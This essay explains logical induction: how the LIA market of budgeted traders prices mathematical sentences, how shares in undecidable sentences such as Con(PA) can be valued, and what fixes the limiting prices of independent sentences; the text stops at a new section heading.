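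A trader whose losses never reach its budget trades exactly as before. Any trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough not to affect its trades. For example, the trader that buys "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day is never down more than $4.50. With a budget of $4 it has to stop after day 8, but with a budget of $5 it can continue forever.

Budgets also explain how a proof moves a price. Suppose the earlier strategies, which demand 0.7 − V and 2(0.4 − V), each have a budget of $1. At 50 cents, the buyer loses 10 cents a day in worlds where the sentence is false, and the seller loses 10 cents a day in worlds where it is true. If a proof arrives on day 5, the worlds in which the buyer was losing are no longer plausible, so it can continue. The seller is now losing in every plausible world, and its budget runs out on day 10. From day 11 only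 the buyer's demand remains, and the price rises to 70 cents. Traders willing to pay more would push it higher. If no proof or refutation ever arrived, both would run out of money on day 10.

### Adding up every efficient trader

No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm cannot pick out the efficient traders directly. Instead, it lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a pair's program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program finishes and outputs a valid trading strategy, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that pair makes no trade. Every pair therefore acts as an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears on the list with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

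The kth trader joins on day k. TradingFirm includes a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget b and multiplies that copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. For example, the third trader's $5 copy has a weight of 1/256. There are infinitely many copies, but a computer can still write down the total. Only n traders have joined by day n, and their possible losses so far are bounded, so each trader's copies with budgets above a certain size place identical orders before weighting and can be combined into a single term.

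The weights also keep the firm's losses small. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b is 2, so the firm is never more than $2 down in any plausible world. Since the other copies can cost it at most $2,

firm's net worth ≥ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (copy's net worth) − 2

for every copy. Now suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. Missing the days before it joins changes its net worth by only a finite amount, so it still exploits the market, and so does its copy with a large enough budget. That copy's net worth has no upper limit, so by the inequality the firm's has none either, and the firm exploits the market too. But each day LIA passes the firm's strategy to MarketMaker, which keeps the firm's total gain below $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market, and LIA is a logical inductor.

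The same inequality limits how much each copy can gain. The firm's net worth stays below $1, so the copy's net worth stays below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the third trader's $5 copy, that limit is $768.

LIA starts with no understanding of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its input from a theorem prover as a stream of facts about numbered sentences, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". MarketMaker gives a price of zero to any sentence that doesn't appear in the day's order, so in the early days LIA assigns probability zero to nearly every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2". It learns about numbers only through traders that profit from regularities in the stream.

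### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical inductors as having "abysmal runtime". They give no exact figure for LIA, because its running time depends heavily on the order in which it lists the traders and the fractions. For example, if the day's order involves 30 sentences and three decimal places are enough, the search for prices has about 10⁹⁰ pricings to try, and checking one of them against every pattern of truth values takes about a billion calculations.

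Convergence can be just as slow. The proof's upper limit on the gains of the hundredth trader's $1 copy is 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, a 31-digit sum, and a useful program could easily be much further down the list. The actual gains may be far smaller. But no general guarantee of speed could be good, since no computable rule gives a deadline by which each theorem's price has settled.

Counting in days hides some of the computing time, because the algorithm can spend any amount of time on a day. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, a post by one of the paper's authors, uses this fact. It keeps a logical inductor's prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth entry is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. According to the post, no exponential-time trader can exploit the shortened sequence if the deductive process is shortened in the same way. If one could, a polynomial-time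 trader could exploit the original market by copying its trades on those days. By day 65,536, for example, the polynomial time limit is large enough to cover the exponential-time trader's work on the fourth entry.

So a market built to resist fast traders already contains a shortened sequence of prices that resists much slower traders. This weakens the objection that polynomial time is an arbitrary choice, since the standards for different classes of traders are nested. It does not reduce the computation needed for any price. The converse also fails, because the shortened sequence can meet the stricter standard while the prices on the days in between never converge.

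LIA also cannot concentrate on a particular question. Someone who wants a probability for Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct it to related sentences and has to wait while it prices whatever its traders trade. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a small version that covers a limited subject, uses a collection of very fast traders, and replaces the exhaustive search with a standard approximation method. In 2016 they left open whether this version would learn logical patterns well in practice.

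### From prices back to traders

LIA shows that a market of traders can produce inexploitable prices. An online post, *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, argues for the converse: for any logical inductor, however its prices were computed, some market containing all the efficient traders reproduces those prices. The post draws an analogy to decision theory, where the result that maximizing expected utility leads to sensible choices is less useful than the result that anyone whose choices are sensible in certain ways can be described as maximizing expected utility.

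The argument starts with one trader, T, and a sequence of prices that T cannot exploit. A second trader, M, always takes the other side, so that when T buys three shares, M sells three, and purchases and sales balance at the given prices. This balance proves nothing by itself, because M can produce it at any prices, even if "1 + 1 = 2" sells for 50 cents forever.

In that market, T can buy a share every day, and once the theorem is proved, M loses 50 cents on each one, so M goes broke whatever its budget. But if T cannot exploit the prices, its gains under a budget have a ceiling, and M's losses have the same ceiling because M's trades are the reverse of T's. If the ceiling is $40, M never goes broke with a budget of $41. To extend the result to all efficient traders, the post lets M take the other side of their combined orders.

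The post's proof has two gaps, both repairable. If M reverses T's order at every price, purchases and sales always balance, so balance alone doesn't single out the prices the market was supposed to reproduce. M therefore needs an additional demand that pulls each price towards its target. For example, it could also order a number of shares equal to the target price minus the current price. This extra demand is zero at the target, so it costs M nothing there. *Market Logic I*, a later post that rebuilds logical induction in a more general way, notes that a wealthy enough trader can hold a price in place by countering any pressure to move it.

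The other gap is in the step to infinitely many traders. Contrary to the post, a finite total budget doesn't guarantee that M's losses stay bounded, because a budget limits a trader's losses but not its gains, and infinitely many finite gains can add up to an infinite one. LIA avoids this problem because MarketMaker keeps the whole firm's gains below $1. For other logical inductors, one can give each trader a weight small enough to offset its maximum gain, so that the total weighted gain is finite. The market then exists, but there may be no way to compute the weights.

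A commenter on the post also points out that LIA itself has no trader like M. The firm trades against MarketMaker, which may lose up to $1 over all time. In *Market Logic I*, the traders bear all the risk instead. Suppose Alice has 70 cents to spend on shares and Bob has 30 cents to bet against them. At a price of 70 cents, Alice buys one share. Bob sells one that he doesn't own, which brings his cash to exactly $1, enough to cover the share if it ends up worth $1. If the price falls to 50 cents, Alice has lost 20 cents and Bob has gained 20, and the market maker is unaffected.

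### Whether beliefs are prices

LIA's beliefs are literally market prices. Its probability for a sentence, which is its only belief about that sentence, is the price at which orders in a simulated market nearly balance, or $0 or $1 if the orders push the price to that limit.

The converse result supports a weaker claim about other logical inductors, that their probabilities match the prices in some market. As the post notes, the algorithm that produced those probabilities need not simulate a market. The market also doesn't explain the probabilities, because M's orders are calculated from them. Different budgets give different markets with the same prices. An inexploitable reasoner need not contain any traders, just as a person whose choices fit a utility function need not consult one.

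The converse also provides less than the decision-theory result it is modeled on. Slides from a 2016 talk on the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues list simple axioms from which expected utility and ordinary probability follow, and put question marks where the axioms for logical uncertainty should be. The converse doesn't supply those missing axioms, because it assumes the whole criterion.

If the converse holds, a market could produce the beliefs of any inexploitable reasoner, not only those of LIA. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues treat the number assigned to a sentence both as a degree of confidence and as a stance on which bets are desirable. Every logical inductor's numbers could then be read in both ways.

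A separate rule, not the balancing of orders, determines what a share is worth. This rule uses plausible worlds that obey classical logic, which is why the prices come to obey the laws of probability. *Market Logic I* shows this with an unpublished version by the researcher Sam Eisenstat that uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1. The meaning of a price therefore depends on the rule for valuing shares, which never gives a single answer for an undecidable sentence.

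## What a share in an undecidable sentence is worth

If shares pay out only on the basis of what PA proves or refutes, a share in Con(PA) never pays out, whether it cost 10 cents or 90. The settlement problem is that it is then hard to see how either price could be a mistake, or how believing Con(PA) to degree 0.9 would differ from believing it to degree 0.1.

### Beliefs that no bet can measure

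Ramsey and de Finetti read a person's beliefs off the prices at which that person will bet. This takes for granted that somebody finds out whether each sentence is true and pays accordingly. The objection to prices for independent sentences can be set out as an argument:

1. To believe a sentence to some degree is to be disposed to buy and sell bets on it at some price.
2. If nobody will ever pay out on a bet, nothing is at stake in it, and one price is as good as another.
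3. Nobody will ever pay out on a bet on an independent sentence, because payment requires a proof or a refutation.
4. So there are no degrees of belief in independent sentences.

De Finetti might have accepted this conclusion. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that most interpreters overlook de Finetti's restriction of probabilities to events and propositions that someone can verify. Berkovitz also argues that de Finetti saw betting as a way to measure beliefs, not define them. De Finetti worried that people facing a bookie would have reasons to hide their real probabilities, a worry that would make no sense if those probabilities were just their betting behavior.

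This reading weakens the first premise, because an opinion can exist even when a particular instrument fails to measure it. But it doesn't help much with Con(PA), because de Finetti also held that a notion has real meaning only if there is some conceivable way to measure it.

The third premise depends on which theory's proofs the bookmaker accepts. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, proves Con(PA), so a bookmaker who accepted its proofs could pay out. The same problem then arises for sentences that set theory leaves undecided, such as the claim that set theory is consistent.

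### Paying for proofs or for opinions

One way to guarantee payment is to bet on whether someone will prove a sentence by a deadline. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes such bets. Alice stakes 50 coins that Bob will have no proof of P by the deadline, and Bob stakes 10 that he will. These stakes imply a probability of 10/60 that Bob will have a proof. If Charlie then stakes 50 coins that he will have a proof himself, the implied probability that he will is one half. Someone who has secretly found a proof will want to stake as much as possible, which pushes the implied probability towards 1.

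A bet that P will be proved by a deadline can always be settled at the deadline, even if P is independent. But if the bets are about proofs in PA, a bet on Con(PA) should cost nothing, and so should a bet on its negation. Those prices correctly reflect the prospects of a proof, but not anyone's opinion about whether PA is consistent.

Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, argues that low prices for both a sentence and its negation can be rational. On this account, a bet on A becomes worth $1 only when A becomes known. A sensible person might offer less than 50 cents for a bet that the defendant in a famous murder case was guilty, and less than 50 cents for a bet that the defendant was not, because the truth may never come out. Weatherson credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with observing that a Dutch book argument can't show this to be a mistake. The argument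 depends on the two bets together being worth a sure dollar, which is the point in dispute.

Weatherson's prices still have to obey rules. One is that a consequence can't cost less than what it follows from. Another is

Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

If B is "not A", classical logic makes the right-hand side 1 + 0, so the two prices add up to 1. Intuitionistic logic does not count "A or not A" as a logical truth, so the price of that sentence can be below 1, and so can the sum. Weatherson argues that when bets pay only on what becomes known, prices avoid a Dutch book if and only if they obey the rules for intuitionistic logic.

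If a share pays only when PA proves its sentence, the prices break even these looser rules. PA uses classical logic, so it proves "Con(PA) or not Con(PA)", and a share in that sentence pays $1. PA proves neither half, so shares in the halves pay nothing. The equation would then read 0 + 0 = 1 + 0, which is false, so these prices are not probabilities in either logic.

Bets can also pay according to later opinion. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market for questions whose answers nobody can check. The market has some chance of closing after each forecast. It then pays nearly all the forecasters by comparing their forecast p with the final forecast q, using the score

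q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals q. The design relies on the final forecaster having more information than earlier ones, and so being a reasonable substitute for the truth. That works less well for Con(PA). A forecaster who has seen a billion more theorems of PA is no closer to a proof or refutation, so the market might reward people only for guessing what the last forecaster would say.

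### Value without payment

Garrabrant and colleagues keep bets on truth but don't require them to ever pay out. Instead, they value a share in φ by what it is worth in each plausible world. If φ is independent, worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false both remain plausible forever. A trader who bought one share for 40 cents on day 10 is still 60 cents ahead in the worlds where φ is true, and 40 cents behind in the worlds where it is false, on day one billion.

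In logical induction, a bet that never pays out can still have something at stake. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two sentences, φ and ψ, where PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5.

| φ | ψ | Value of the shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $20 | +$15 |
| true | false | $10 | +$5 |
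| false | true | $10 | +$5 |
| false | false | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", no plausible world makes both sentences false, so the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. This holds even though the deductive process never settles which sentence is true and the trader never receives a payout. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market. The two prices in a logical inductor must therefore rise until they add up to nearly $1 or more. Con(PA) and its negation are the simplest pair of this kind.

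Such gains increase how much a trader can risk in LIA, because Budgeter limits a trader by its net worth in each plausible world. A trader with a budget of $1 and the $5 gain above can risk at least $6 on its next order, whatever sentences that order involves. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, a post about markets for mathematical claims, describes the arrangement as a standing offer by the market maker to exchange a share in a sentence plus a share in its negation for $1, even if the sentence is independent.

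A trader can also use up its whole budget on an independent sentence. Suppose it has a budget of $1 and buys two shares of Con(PA) at 50 cents each. In worlds where Con(PA) is false, it has lost the full dollar. PA never rules those worlds out, so Budgeter blocks all the trader's later orders. Traders who bet on independent sentences therefore risk their influence on future prices, even though the bets are never settled.

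### What logical ties leave open

The trader in the example profits because the market's prices for φ and ψ conflict with the logical relation between the two sentences. Such a relation constrains the combination of prices but may not determine each price. For example, Con(PA) and its negation can cost 40 and 60 cents, or 90 and 10, without giving traders a riskless profit.

Trading in φ alone doesn't fix its price either. Suppose φ is independent and always costs 40 cents, and a trader can lose at most $6 in any plausible world. The trader can hold at most 15 shares, because more would lose over $6 if φ is false, so it can never be more than $9 ahead. If it sells instead, it can sell at most 10 shares, which lose 60 cents each if φ is true, so it can gain at most $4. The same reasoning applies to any constant price strictly between $0 and $1. A price of zero would fail because a trader could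 collect free shares without limit.

An opinion about a sentence independent of PA could matter if the sentence had consequences that PA decides. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* considers a similar case, claims like "Bob is responsible for the murder", which future observations may never confirm. According to the post, people care about such claims because they are correlated with things that can be checked, such as whether the murder rate would fall if Bob went to jail.

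An independent sentence φ does have consequences that PA decides, but PA proves all of them. If φ implied some θ that PA refutes, PA would refute φ too, and φ would not be independent. The same holds for ¬φ, which is also independent. Settled bets on the consequences of Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) therefore can't favor one sentence over the other. A trader might still buy φ because it resembles sentences that PA went on to prove, and in LIA that could move the price. But resemblance is a weaker guide than implication, and no later proof will show whether the trader was right about φ.

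For an extreme case, suppose we add a new sentence symbol C to the language of PA and no axioms about it. C has logical ties only to sentences built from it, such as "C and 7 is prime". LIA still gives C a price, but the price depends on how the algorithm lists its traders and divides up their budgets, since the theorems contain no information about C. The settlement objection seems right about C. A trader can lose its budget by betting against the price, but it is hard to say what the price is a belief about. The price of Con(PA) is easier to interpret as a belief, because Con(PA) has a definite meaning and many ties to other sentences, though those ties still don't determine what its price should be.

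Valuing shares by worlds does not assume that an undecidable sentence is really true or really false. Every plausible world assigns φ a truth value, but the definition of exploitation never singles out one world as the actual one. Someone who thinks there is no fact about φ beyond what PA proves can treat the worlds as different ways of completing PA, and the price as the weight given to those that include φ.

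The method assumes that a share in φ and a share in "not φ" are together worth $1. *Market Logic II*, the sequel to the post about Alice and Bob's trades, points out that a Dutch book argument supports this only if the bet is certain to be resolved. An intuitionist, or anyone else who doubts that classical logic applies to undecidable sentences, therefore has no reason to accept that the trader in the example made $5. But the assumption is modest for someone who already accepts PA's theorems, since "φ or not φ" is one of them.

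### Bets settled by a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose bets that lead to real payments without relying on a formal theory. They object that logical induction doesn't explain why anyone should trust a theory like PA. They think the explanation should ideally be that traders who use the theory make money.

They also object that logical induction ignores the relation between "some number has property F" and claims about particular numbers. This is overstated, because PA proves that if 7 has F then some number does, so in the long run the price of the general claim can't be lower than the price of the claim about 7.

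Their proposal starts from the kinds of sentence that a computer could check one case at a time. Here F is a property that a computer can test.

| Form of the sentence | Example | How a bet on it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Some x has F | A certain program halts | The holder gets $1 when an example turns up |
| Every x has F | Con(PA) | The holder gets $1 now and returns it if a counterexample turns up |
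| For every x there is a y | There are infinitely many primes | No finite check proves or refutes it |
| For some x, every y | Some program on a given infinite list never halts | No finite check proves or refutes it |

The second row largely solves the settlement problem for Con(PA). The holder of a share gets a dollar and must return it if anyone finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. If PA is consistent, the holder keeps the dollar forever, even though PA never proves Con(PA). This also works for a Gödel sentence, which can be put in the same form. No finite check can ever show that the dollar is safe for good, but the bet still has something at stake because its two sides have different payoffs.

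Sentences with both "every" and "some" are harder. An obvious method, checking a larger range of numbers each day, can give their shares the wrong value. Under this method, a share in "for some x, every y has the relation R to x" would be worth $1 on day t if, for some x up to t, every y up to t has the relation R to x. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the counterexample "some x is at least as large as every y". This sentence is false because there is no largest number. But t is at least as large as every number up to t, so the share would be worth $1 every day.

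No computable rule can give shares daily values that converge to $1 for every true sentence and to $0 for every false one if the sentences can have two or more alternating layers of "every" and "some". Rounding those values to 0 or 1 would give guesses that converge to the truth, so truth for such sentences would be limit-computable, but a standard theorem of computability theory shows that it isn't.

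They therefore replace the formula with a game that the logician Jaakko Hintikka used to explain the meaning of "every" and "some". The holder of a share plays the Verifier, and whoever took the other side of the bet plays the Falsifier. The Verifier chooses a number for each "some" and the Falsifier chooses one for each "every", in the order these words occur in the sentence. When no such words are left, a computation determines who gets the dollar.

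In the game for "some x is at least as large as every y", the Verifier might choose 1,000, and the Falsifier wins by answering 1,001. For the claim that there are infinitely many primes, the Falsifier might choose a million, and the Verifier wins by answering 1,000,003, the next prime. Players may also name several numbers at once, which helps a Verifier who knows that either 3 or 5 is an example but not which.

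The market consists of programs that trade sentences and play games against each other. If one program buys a sentence for 60 cents and another buys its negation for 40 cents, the winner of their game takes the dollar. Each program can spend only its own money. A program exploits the market if its actual cash grows without limit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no program exploits the market's equilibrium prices and that these prices converge. The price of a sentence approaches $1 if some computable strategy for the Verifier beats every computable Falsifier, and $0 if some computable strategy for the Falsifier beats every computable Verifier.

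This market does better than a logical inductor on Con(PA). The Falsifier has to name a number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. No such number exists, so the price goes to $1. A logical inductor over PA never becomes certain of a sentence that PA doesn't prove, such as Con(PA).

The comparison is reversed for other sentences. PA easily proves, for example, that for every program there is a number b such that the program halts within b steps if it halts at all. If the program halts, b can be the number of steps it takes, and if it doesn't, any b will do. A logical inductor's price for this sentence therefore goes to $1. But a Verifier who could always supply a suitable b could solve the halting problem by running each program for b steps, so no computable strategy always wins for the Verifier. The Falsifier has no sure win either, because a suitable b exists for every program and some Verifier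 will happen to choose it. The convergence result gives no value for this sentence.

The paper explicitly leaves open what happens to sentences for which neither side has a computable winning strategy. The blog version suggests that their prices might depend on the order in which the market lists its programs, which also determines LIA's price for C. It describes the price of a "some x, every y" sentence as the probability that someone will actually construct an x that survives every y anyone constructs. If a winning strategy exists but is hard to find, the price may be low. A bet of this kind always has a definite meaning, but it is no longer simply a bet that the sentence is true.

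### Prices without classical rules

*Market Logic II* drops the rule that every sentence is finally worth either $1 or nothing. It starts with goods priced between $0 and $1 and considers which contracts on them a market maker could offer without risk. These contracts serve as the logical connectives.

| Contract | What it pays | Value |
|---|---|---|
| not G | $1 minus the price of G | 60 cents |
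| G or not G, weak version | whichever is worth more | 60 cents |
| G or not G, strong version | the sum of both, up to $1 | $1 |
| G and not G, weak version | whichever is worth less | 40 cents |
| G and not G, strong version | the sum of both minus $1, but at least 0 | 0 |

The classical law "G or not G" therefore holds for one kind of "or" but not for the weak kind, where it is worth $1 only when the price of G is $0 or $1. "Not not G" always has the same value as G, unlike in intuitionistic logic, where a sentence need not follow from its double negation.

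The post notes that these rules closely resemble Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. *Infinitesimally False*, another post that uses this logic, suggests that it naturally suits vague statements such as "that box is small". *Market Logic II* also recommends its logic for vague ideas. But Con(PA) doesn't seem vague in this way. Someone who prices it at 40 cents is presumably unsure whether a proof of 0 = 1 exists, and doesn't think that such a proof 60% exists.

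The contracts also lose information that probabilities keep, because a contract's value depends only on the prices of its parts. Suppose A and B each cost 50 cents. The probability of "A and B" is 50% if B is equivalent to A, and zero if B is equivalent to "not A". But the weak "and" is worth 50 cents in both cases, and the strong "and" is worth nothing in both. So neither contract can represent the logical relations that constrain the price of an undecidable sentence in a logical inductor. The post leaves open when such a market would come to treat its goods classically.

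A commenter on *Market Logic II* proposes an alternative that keeps those ties. Shares still pay $1 or nothing, and a trader may exchange a share in A and a share in B for a share in "A and B" and a share in "A or B". This rule applies Weatherson's equation to trading and is safe in both classical and intuitionistic logic. It makes the prices of A and "not A" add up to $1 only if "A or not A" already trades at $1.

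## The limiting price of an independent sentence

The price of a theorem goes to $1 because traders can profit by buying it for as long as the price stays lower. An independent sentence has no proof or refutation to move its price. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that its price settles strictly between $0 and $1, and that the limiting prices of all sentences together obey the laws of probability. Their theorems don't determine the exact price, and different logical inductors can settle on very different prices for the same sentence.

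### Why the price settles

For every sentence φ, the prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ) and so on converge to a limiting price, P∞(φ). If they didn't, the price would keep falling below some level, say 40 cents, and rising above a higher one, say 60 cents. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it once the price rose above 60.

A continuous version of this trader starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents and holds a full share once it reaches 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. It never holds more than one share, so it is never more than 45 cents down, and each round earns it at least 10 cents. Once the trader has sold its share, its profit is in cash and doesn't depend on whether φ is true, so the argument works even if nobody ever settles φ.

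LIA's upper bound on each efficient trader's gains also limits the number of such swings, but it doesn't show when the last one will come.

### A probability over completions

The limiting prices are coherent. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1 and every refutable sentence a limiting price of 0. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. By Gaifman's theorem, there is then a probability distribution over the completions of PA under which the limiting price P∞(φ) of each sentence φ is the probability that a completion contains φ.

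The addition rule applies to independent sentences too. Suppose φ and ψ are independent, PA proves that they are not both true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 60. Each day, a trader sells one share of φ and one of ψ for 70 cents and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. If either sentence is true, the trader owes $1 on the share of that sentence and is owed $1 on the share of "φ or ψ". If neither is true, all three shares are worthless. The trader makes 10 cents a day in every plausible world.

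This trader must wait until the prices are close to their limits and the deductive process has ruled out that both sentences are true. There may be no way to work out when that is, but some possible program has a late enough day written into it. The criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market, including traders that nobody could pick out, so the proof only needs this program to exist.

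Coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an algorithm published by Abram Demski in 2012 already had it. The limit-computable process that converges on a single completion of PA has it too. For each independent sentence, that process ends up certain of either the sentence or its negation without a proof of either, which a logical inductor can't do.

### Why the price can't settle at 0 or 1

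Garrabrant and colleagues call the next result non-dogmatism. If PA does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0, and if PA does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is below 1. The limiting price of an independent sentence is therefore strictly between 0 and 1.

The argument for the lower bound uses a trader with one dollar that buys a share of φ when the price first falls below 50 cents, another when it first falls below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time.

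| Purchase | Price is below | Total spent is below | Shares held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | $0.50 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1/4 | $0.75 | 2 |
| 3rd | 1/8 | $0.875 | 3 |
| 10th | 1/1,024 | $0.9991 | 10 |
| kth | 1/2ᵏ | $1 − 1/2ᵏ | k |

If the price went to 0, it would fall below every threshold, and the trader would eventually make every purchase on the list. After k purchases it has spent less than $1 and holds k shares. PA never refutes φ, so on every day some plausible world makes φ true, and in that world the shares are worth k dollars. The trader's possible gains have no limit and its losses never reach $1, so it exploits the market. The price can't go to 1 either, because a trader could exploit the market in the same way by selling φ as its price rises past 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on.

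The trader never collects these gains if φ is independent. The proof works because the definition of exploitation counts gains in any plausible world. If it counted only gains that occur in every plausible world, this trader would not exploit the market. Someone who thinks an unsettled bet is worth nothing could therefore object that the criterion assumes open-mindedness about independent sentences without justifying it.

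The best reply is that the market has taken in less than a dollar and will owe k dollars if φ is ever proved. No general method can tell which unproved sentences will never be proved, so the market has to allow for this debt on all of them. The reply is weaker for a sentence that mathematicians have already shown to be independent of PA, since they know the debt will never fall due.

Statisticians have a similar principle, which Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. A reasonable person gives probability 0 or 1 only to what is logically false or true. One reason is that Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability from 0. Logical inductors may break the rule on particular days, but they can recover, because new orders can raise a price from zero. In the limit they obey a version of the rule with provability in place of logical truth. The limiting price of a sentence is 1 exactly when PA proves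 it and 0 exactly when PA refutes it.

### Theories with infinitely many axioms

Infinitely many sentences can each have a positive limiting price even if the probability that they are all true is zero. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the infinitely many axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). Suppose a market starts from pure logic alone, in a language that includes the symbol "∈" but has no axioms about it. Each axiom of ZFC is then independent. If the market priced the axioms like separate fair coin flips, the probability that the first ten are all true would be 1/1,024, and the probability that all of them are true would be zero.

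Uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. If a program can list sentences that are together consistent with the theory, then for any logical inductor over that theory, there is a number ε above zero such that every sentence on the list has a limiting price of at least ε. Suppose the nth sentence on the list is "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true". If ZFC is consistent, each of these sentences has a limiting price of at least ε, so the lottery has a chance of at least ε of drawing a completion that satisfies all of ZFC.

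The proof uses a sequence of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of sentences on the list, each for less than 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it spends at most $1. If the limiting prices had no positive lower bound, it would eventually buy all k + 1 shares. Because the list is consistent, all its sentences are true in some plausible world, and in that world trader k would have a profit of at least k dollars.

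Each of these traders has a limited gain, so none of them exploits the market alone. But a single efficient trader can combine scaled-down copies of some of them:

| Trader number | Scale | Most it can lose | Possible gain is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | $0.50 | $1 |
| 8 | 1/4 | $0.25 | $2 |
| 24 | 1/8 | $0.125 | $3 |
| j × 2ʲ | 1/2ʲ | $1/2ʲ | $j |

The possible losses add up to at most $1, while the possible gains have no limit. Without the floor, the combined trader would exploit the market, so the floor must exist.

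The floor also lets us add axioms to a market that is already running. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this formula to each day's prices, capping the values at 1, and prove that the new prices form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ as an extra axiom. The method also works for an infinite list of axioms added one per day. Without the floor, the formula might divide by prices that shrink to zero.

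A market over pure logic can therefore become a market over PA. Garrabrant's 2016 post *Universal Inductors* builds on this idea. A universal inductor has a probability distribution for each day over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and each bit can stand for a sentence of any language. *What Are Universal Inductors, Again?* describes how fixing the bits that stand for proved theorems of a theory, such as PA or ZFC, produces a logical inductor over that theory.

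### Simpler sentences have higher floors

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a lower limit for each independent sentence. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ on some fixed general-purpose computer. For any logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that every independent φ satisfies

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

*Logical Induction* calls these the Occam bounds. The price of a sentence with a 10-bit program can't settle below C/1,024, while the price of one that needs 30 bits could settle near C divided by a billion.

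The proof is like the previous one, except that trader k can buy up to k + 1 shares of every sentence. It buys φ only when the price is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ. These amounts add up to at most $1 over all sentences, because no program on this kind of computer is the beginning of another. No program can compute κ, but the trader can keep searching for shorter programs for φ and raise its offer when it finds one.

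The bounds limit how close a price can get to 0 or 1, but a simple sentence can still settle at 2 cents and a complicated one at 50 cents. The constant C differs between inductors, and the theorem doesn't specify its value. A program that prints φ needs only a few extra bits to print "not φ", so the two sentences have nearly the same complexity and the bounds don't favor either one.

### Choosing the limit in advance

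None of these theorems excludes any particular number between 0 and 1 as the limiting price. A small change to LIA makes the price of a chosen independent sentence φ converge to any fraction a, such as 0.9.

The change adds one more trader, called the anchor. When a share of φ costs V, the anchor orders a − V shares. With a = 0.9, it buys 0.4 shares at 50 cents, does nothing at 90 cents, and sells 0.05 shares at 95 cents. The other traders in TradingFirm keep their budget limits and small weights, while the anchor has full weight and no budget limit.

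At a price of 50 cents, the anchor's order gains 20 cents if φ is true and loses 20 cents if φ is false. Someone who gave φ a probability of 0.9 would expect a profit of 18 − 2 = 16 cents, which is 0.4² dollars. The same calculation at any price gives

a × (gain if φ is true) + (1 − a) × (gain if φ is false) = (a − V)².

This is positive at every price except a, so by the standard of its own probability the anchor never makes a bad trade.

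But the anchor can't keep making money either. MarketMaker keeps the whole firm's gain below $1 in every world, and the other traders are never more than $2 down in any plausible world. The anchor is therefore always less than $3 ahead in every plausible world. Since φ is independent, worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false both stay plausible, and the limit of $3 applies in both. An average of two amounts below $3 is also below $3, so the daily squares can never add up to more than 3:

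(a − P₁(φ))² + (a − P₂(φ))² + (a − P₃(φ))² + … ≤ 3.

An infinite series of squares can have a finite sum only if its terms shrink to zero, so the price converges to a. Each day on which the price is 10 cents or more from a adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so there can be at most 300 such days in total.

The modified algorithm is still a logical inductor, because the anchor can lose only a limited amount to the other traders. With a = 0.9, its average gain is never negative and its gain if φ is true stays below $3, so it can't lose more than $27 if φ is false. This bound requires φ to be independent. If PA proved φ, the worlds where φ is false would be ruled out, and the anchor could keep selling shares certain to pay $1 for 95 cents every day, which would let other traders exploit the market.

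This appears to be the first construction of a logical inductor for which anyone could state the limiting price of a particular independent sentence.

### How much freedom this leaves

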